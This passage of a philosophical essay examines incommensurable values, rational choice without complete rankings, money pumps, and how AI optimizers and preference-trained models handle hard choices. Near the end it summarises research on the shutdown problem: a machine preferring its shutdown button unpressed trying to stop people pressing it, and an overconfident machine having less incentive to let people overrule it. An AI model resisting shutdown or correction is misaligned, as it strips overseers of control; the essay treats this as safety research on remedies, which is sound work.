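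Suppose the act also makes S more likely at M's expense. It still improves our prospects at every rate from 0.5 to 2 units of discovery per unit of friendship, as long as it moves no more than about five chances in a million from M to S. If it moves more, it is neither better nor worse, because the lost friendship outweighs the gains at some rates. The same limit applies to moving chances from S to M. So someone who believes in incommensurability and wants to improve the future should look for acts that reduce the risk of bad futures without much affecting which good future we get.

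## What an optimizer can and cannot do without a complete ranking

Reducing the risk of R, the future of war and misery, doesn't require a ranking of M and S. But some choices favour one of them over the other. A believer in incommensurability might say that no optimizer could put such futures in order, where an optimizer is any agent or procedure that picks the option ranked highest by a given standard. That could mean three things:

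- No complete ranking of the futures by goodness exists, so there is nothing for the optimizer to find.
- The optimizer can use a complete ranking, but the ranking will contain verdicts that the values themselves do not supply.
- Nobody can choose rationally between the futures.

Suppose that M+ is better than M, and that S is incommensurable with both. Five complete rankings keep M+ above M, with S above M+, level with M+, between M+ and M, level with M, or below M. An optimizer could use any of the five, but it would be adding a place for S that the original ordering doesn't determine. Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that we can fill the gaps in any transitive ordering without reversing its verdicts. The resulting ranking may still be unusable, since some complete rankings of infinite populations have no finite description.

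The positions in the debate support different claims:

| View of M and S | Does a complete ranking exist? | Does an optimizer's ranking add anything? | Can we choose rationally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomparable (Raz) | No | Yes | Yes |
| On a par (Chang) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Incomparable, and rational choice requires comparability | No | Yes | No |
| "Better" is vague (Broome) | Yes, but it is indeterminate which | Yes, extra precision | Yes, though the right choice may be indeterminate |
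| An exact ranking is hidden | Yes | Not if it is the right one | Yes, though perhaps only by luck |

Rational choice is impossible only on the view that the options are incomparable and that rational choice requires comparability. Kraay uses this view in his argument about God. Raz denies that rational choice requires comparability, and Chang denies that the options are incomparable.

### Optimal and maximal futures

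Whether we can choose rationally without a complete ranking also depends on what a rational choice requires. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes two standards in *Reason and Justice*. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every alternative, and maximal if no alternative is better. Suppose M, M+ and S are all available at the same cost. Neither M+ nor S is optimal, because neither is at least as good as the other. Both are maximal, because no available option is better than either of them. M is neither optimal nor maximal, because M+ is better.

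If the ranking is complete, every maximal option is also optimal, since an option that isn't worse than an alternative must be at least as good. If it is incomplete, someone who insists on an optimal option can't justify any choice among the three futures. Someone who asks only for a maximal option can justify M+ or S, which Raz would call eligible. Satisficers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them, hold that we may sometimes choose what is good enough, so they might even allow M.

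An optimizer with a fixed exchange rate would never pick certain maximal options. Suppose we can have M, S or the compromise, which has 75 units each of friendship and discovery. The compromise scores higher than M only if a unit of friendship is worth less than 0.6 units of discovery, and higher than S only if it is worth more than about 1.67. So at any single rate, M or S scores higher than the compromise. But neither scores higher at every rate from 0.5 to 2, so the compromise is maximal. It stops being maximal if we can also toss a coin between M and S and we compare gambles by their averages.

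### Permissible steps to a worse future

Choosing maximal options seems harmless in a single decision. The main worry is that a series of such choices can end somewhere worse. A civilization can't exchange one finished history for another, but each generation can change course, and each change wastes some effort. Suppose a society is heading for M, and four later generations each change direction. The table shows what the whole history would contain if nobody changed course again, and what it would be worth in units of discovery at the two extreme rates:

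| Course | Friendship | Discovery | Value if friendship is worth 0.5 | Value if friendship is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (M) | 100 | 60 | 110 | 260 |
| After one change | 48 | 88 | 112 | 184 |
| After two | 76 | 36 | 74 | 188 |
| After three | 24 | 64 | 76 | 112 |
| After four | 52 | 12 | 38 | 116 |

Each turn towards discovery raises the score slightly at a rate of 0.5, and each turn back towards friendship raises it slightly at a rate of 2. So no generation chooses a worse course than the one it inherited. But the society ends up with about half of M's friendship and a fifth of its discovery, although it could have stayed on course for M throughout. An optimizer with a fixed rate would have refused at least one of these turns. At a rate of 0.5 it would refuse to turn back towards friendship, and at a rate of 2 it would refuse to turn towards discovery.

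The loss can also be a payment. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, a musician switches to a slightly worse legal career, then to a slightly worse musical one, and finally pays to get her original musical career back. This sequence is called a money pump. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* describes arguments of this kind as attempts to show that a preference is irrational because it could lead people to pay for something they could have had for free, even when they foresaw every choice.

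In a money pump, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has a reason to make every trade, while someone who finds the options incommensurable is merely permitted to trade. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Our society is unexploitable, at least until someone offers it M back at a price, but it is not opportunistic. Doody argues in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* that people with incomplete preferences are open to money pumps, but that the money-pump argument against intransitive preferences is more serious.

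### Repudiation, commitment and memory

One reply is that constant switching defeats the purpose of choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia, drawing on work by Nien-hê Hsieh, points out that a career succeeds only if the person sticks with it. Small societies rich in friendship probably also need trust that lasts for generations. But the table already includes the losses from switching, and each change was still permissible.

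Broome suggested in 2000 that choosing law over music is also a decision against any worse musical career. If so, a society that has rejected M has already rejected poorer versions of M. It may still choose one of them if it repudiates its earlier decision, and Broome sees nothing irrational in ending up worse off that way. He thinks it would be puzzling only if the society endorsed both decisions. This account works well for a person, but in a society each generation could repudiate the decisions of the one before it. All four changes would then be faultless, yet the society would end up with a much worse history.

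Chang replies that when we commit to one of two options on a par, we create a reason to stay with it. But later generations inherit the chosen course and may not share the commitment behind it.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) suggests a rule that depends on past options, not on what anyone has willed. Under this rule, an agent should not choose anything worse than an option it has turned down. The society may leave M for the course with 48 units of friendship and 88 of discovery, but it may not then move to the course with 76 and 36, because that course is worse than M, which it turned down.

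The rule forbids a switch to something better than our present course only if we have already broken the rule or turned down something better than what we had. The forbidden option would have to be worse than something we had turned down, and by transitivity our present course would be worse than that rejected option too.

A simpler rule is to change course only for something better. This blocks every change in the table, but it can miss gains. If the only route from M to M+ leads through S, the society would refuse to move to S and never reach M+. To avoid this, it has to plan ahead. Petersen proposes a choice rule meant to secure opportunism as well. Petersen's *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom*, listed as forthcoming on PhilPeople, characterises the most permissive rule of this kind for agents with incomplete but transitive preferences. Bradley's *Pick the sugar*, which uses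 the example of choosing between a scuba holiday and a safari, also concludes that people can have incomplete preferences and choose rationally over time.

A comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argues that an agent following Petersen's rule picks a plan at the start and from then on acts as if its preferences were complete. That may be true, but the agent's ranking would then depend on which plan it happened to pick, which would support the claim that an optimizer's ranking adds something to the values.

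These rules also matter to a common argument that any capable agent must be an optimizer. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that we can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. People who write about AI often infer that any other agent will sometimes choose a plan when a better one is available. Thornley replies that no theorem shows this. A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* defends completeness as a reasonable assumption and asks for a concrete example of a powerful, useful system with incomplete preferences. This doesn't answer Thornley's point about the theorems, but the request is fair to make of anyone who hopes to build such a system.

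### Machines that cannot recognise a hard choice

Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that current AI agents cannot tell incommensurable options from equal ones, or from options where one is clearly better. Designers usually give an agent several objectives and combine them.

In scalarised optimization, the agent multiplies each option's score on each objective by a weight and adds up the results. Wang's example is a self-driving car that rates possible paths for safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Engineers set the weights by testing, and nobody claims the weights express a defensible moral judgment. Since every path gets a number, of any two paths, either one scores higher or they tie.

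In Pareto optimization, the agent discards an option if another is at least as good on every objective and better on one. The options that remain form the Pareto front. Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers, used this method to narrow them down, and left the choice among the rest to people. But the front doesn't show which choices are hard. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake can both be on it if each serves a different objective. Two bundles of fruit that a shopper values equally can also both be on it. In our case, the front includes a future with 110 units of friendship and 10 of discovery, even though M is better at every acceptable rate.

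Other signals don't help much either. An agent may divide its probabilities evenly between two actions because they are equally good or because it lacks information. Language models can describe a choice as hard and explain why, but Wang thinks they are imitating a decision-maker, not weighing objectives of their own. Yet a machine that only has to detect when to stop and ask could do so with accurate labels, even if it weighs nothing. Wang accepts that people could in principle train a machine to produce such labels, but doubts they could collect the right data.

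Wang's suggested remedy borrows a model from Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare an ambivalent person to a divided jury. The agent has several scoring functions with slightly different weights and prefers one option only if it scores higher on all of them, as in the set-of-weights model. Suppose the functions use rates of 0.5, 1 and 2, and M+ is M with one more unit of discovery. M+ scores higher than M at all three rates. But S scores higher than M+ at 0.5 and lower at 1 and 2, so the agent reports a hard choice. Each scoring function is an ordinary optimizer with a complete ranking, so a machine made entirely of optimizers could recognise that M+ and S are incommensurable.

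Wang explores this only as a concept, and the designers would still have to choose the weights. If they left out all rates below 1, the agent would rank M+ above S. The designers would also need to compare options in pairs. If they considered only the option that each scoring function scores highest, the compromise between M and S would not be included, and the agent might wrongly discard it.

Wang assumes that incommensurability exists and sets aside the view that hard choices are hard only because we are ignorant, so the argument gives no new reason to believe that M and S have no ranking. It does support the claim that a single set of weights adds rankings of its own. Wang thinks rational choice is still possible. Tossing a coin is a good way to choose between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. For weightier choices, Wang thinks people should deliberate until they form a preference,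 which may mean changing their priorities. No known technology lets machines do this as autonomously as people do, and Wang warns that machines able to change their own objectives might come to pursue goals we don't share.

### Training on forced choices

To train a language model, companies often show people two answers and ask which is better. They use the replies to train a second model that predicts people's preferences, and then use its predictions to adjust the language model. People usually have to choose one answer, even if they find the two incomparable.

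Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that someone who has to choose in this way will look irrational to the machine, because she may choose differently when she sees the same pair again. In the model they build on, a machine that is overconfident about what people want and treats them as irrational has less incentive to let them overrule it. They conclude that the machine should not assume that people's preferences are complete.

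Suppose we repeatedly ask someone to choose between pairs of futures. She always picks M+ over M, but she picks each of them over S only half the time. No fixed set of scores explains this, because M and M+ would both have to score the same as S. So she doesn't regard M and S as exactly equal. But her choices don't show whether a ranking of them exists, because someone who believes there is one correct exchange rate and keeps changing her guess about it would choose the same way.

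Benavoli and colleagues' result is about people's preferences, which could be incomplete even if a complete ranking by goodness existed. It supports the claim about added verdicts, because a model trained on forced answers will contain preferences that people never had.

It might also be useful for a machine's own preferences to be incomplete. Benavoli and colleagues discuss Thornley's proof that a machine that prefers its shutdown button to remain unpressed will try to stop people pressing it, and that a machine with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. If a machine were exactly indifferent between the two outcomes, a small benefit added to one of them would give it such a preference. The same benefit would not do so if the outcomes were incommensurable for the machine, which is why Thornley and Petersen are interested in agents with incomplete preferences. Benavoli and colleagues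 instead give the shutdown instruction absolute priority over the machine's other tasks, a form of Griffin's trumping. Both proposals give a machine certain preferences to make it safer, so neither is evidence about how M compares with S.

### Picking one option from many

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects that keeping a Pareto front only postpones the problem. A content moderation system, for example, has to balance free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy, but it must eventually either remove a post or leave it up. According to Spizzirri, it can decide by an implicit weighting, which brings back the common scale; by an arbitrary tie-break, which gives up the claim to follow human values; or by asking a person every time, which isn't practical for large numbers of decisions.

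But an optimizer can choose from the front without using a weighting. We can't infer an exchange rate from a single choice of S over M+, and no fixed exchange rate could lead someone to pick the compromise over both M and S. An arbitrary choice can also be consistent with our values. A machine that tosses a coin between M+ and S, but never picks M or R when something better is available, doesn't go against any ranking our values support. It would ignore our values only if they also ranked one of M+ and S above the other, and Spizzirri, following Berlin, thinks our values often don't settle such choices.

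Chang's *Human in the Loop!* is stricter about coin tosses. It argues that a machine may toss a coin if it is uncertain how its options compare, if they are incomparable, or if it is indeterminate which is better. But Chang thinks parity never makes a coin toss permissible, so machines should recognise choices between options on a par and wait for people to make them. If M and S were incomparable, choosing between them would, in her view, be outside the scope of rational choice, but a machine could still pick one at random.

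According to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang gave a lecture at Oxford in February 2025 on two fundamental mistakes about human values in the design of AI. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she says that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts their value, and that acting on the distortion at scale leads to misalignment. She thinks the problem is expensive but possible to fix, by building machines that recognise hard choices and leave us to commit ourselves. In a 2025 article in *AI & Society*, McCay also warns that incommensurability may be a serious obstacle to aligning AI with human values.

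Wang objects that a self-driving car would defeat its purpose if it handed every hard choice to its driver, and that we have long let ordinary software make decisions without recognising hard choices. The first objection is weaker for a choice between M and S, because nobody has to make that choice in a fraction of a second.

But a civilization may never face that choice directly, and machines could settle it through many small decisions. Suppose they make a million decisions, each adding a unit of either friendship or discovery. If their weights favour friendship even slightly, they will choose it every time. If they toss a coin, they will add about 500,000 units of each. Neither result is better overall, because the million units of friendship are better at some acceptable exchange rates and the even mixture is better at others. But the fixed weights would steadily push the civilization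 towards a future like M because of a number an engineer chose during testing, while the coin tosses would favour neither future.
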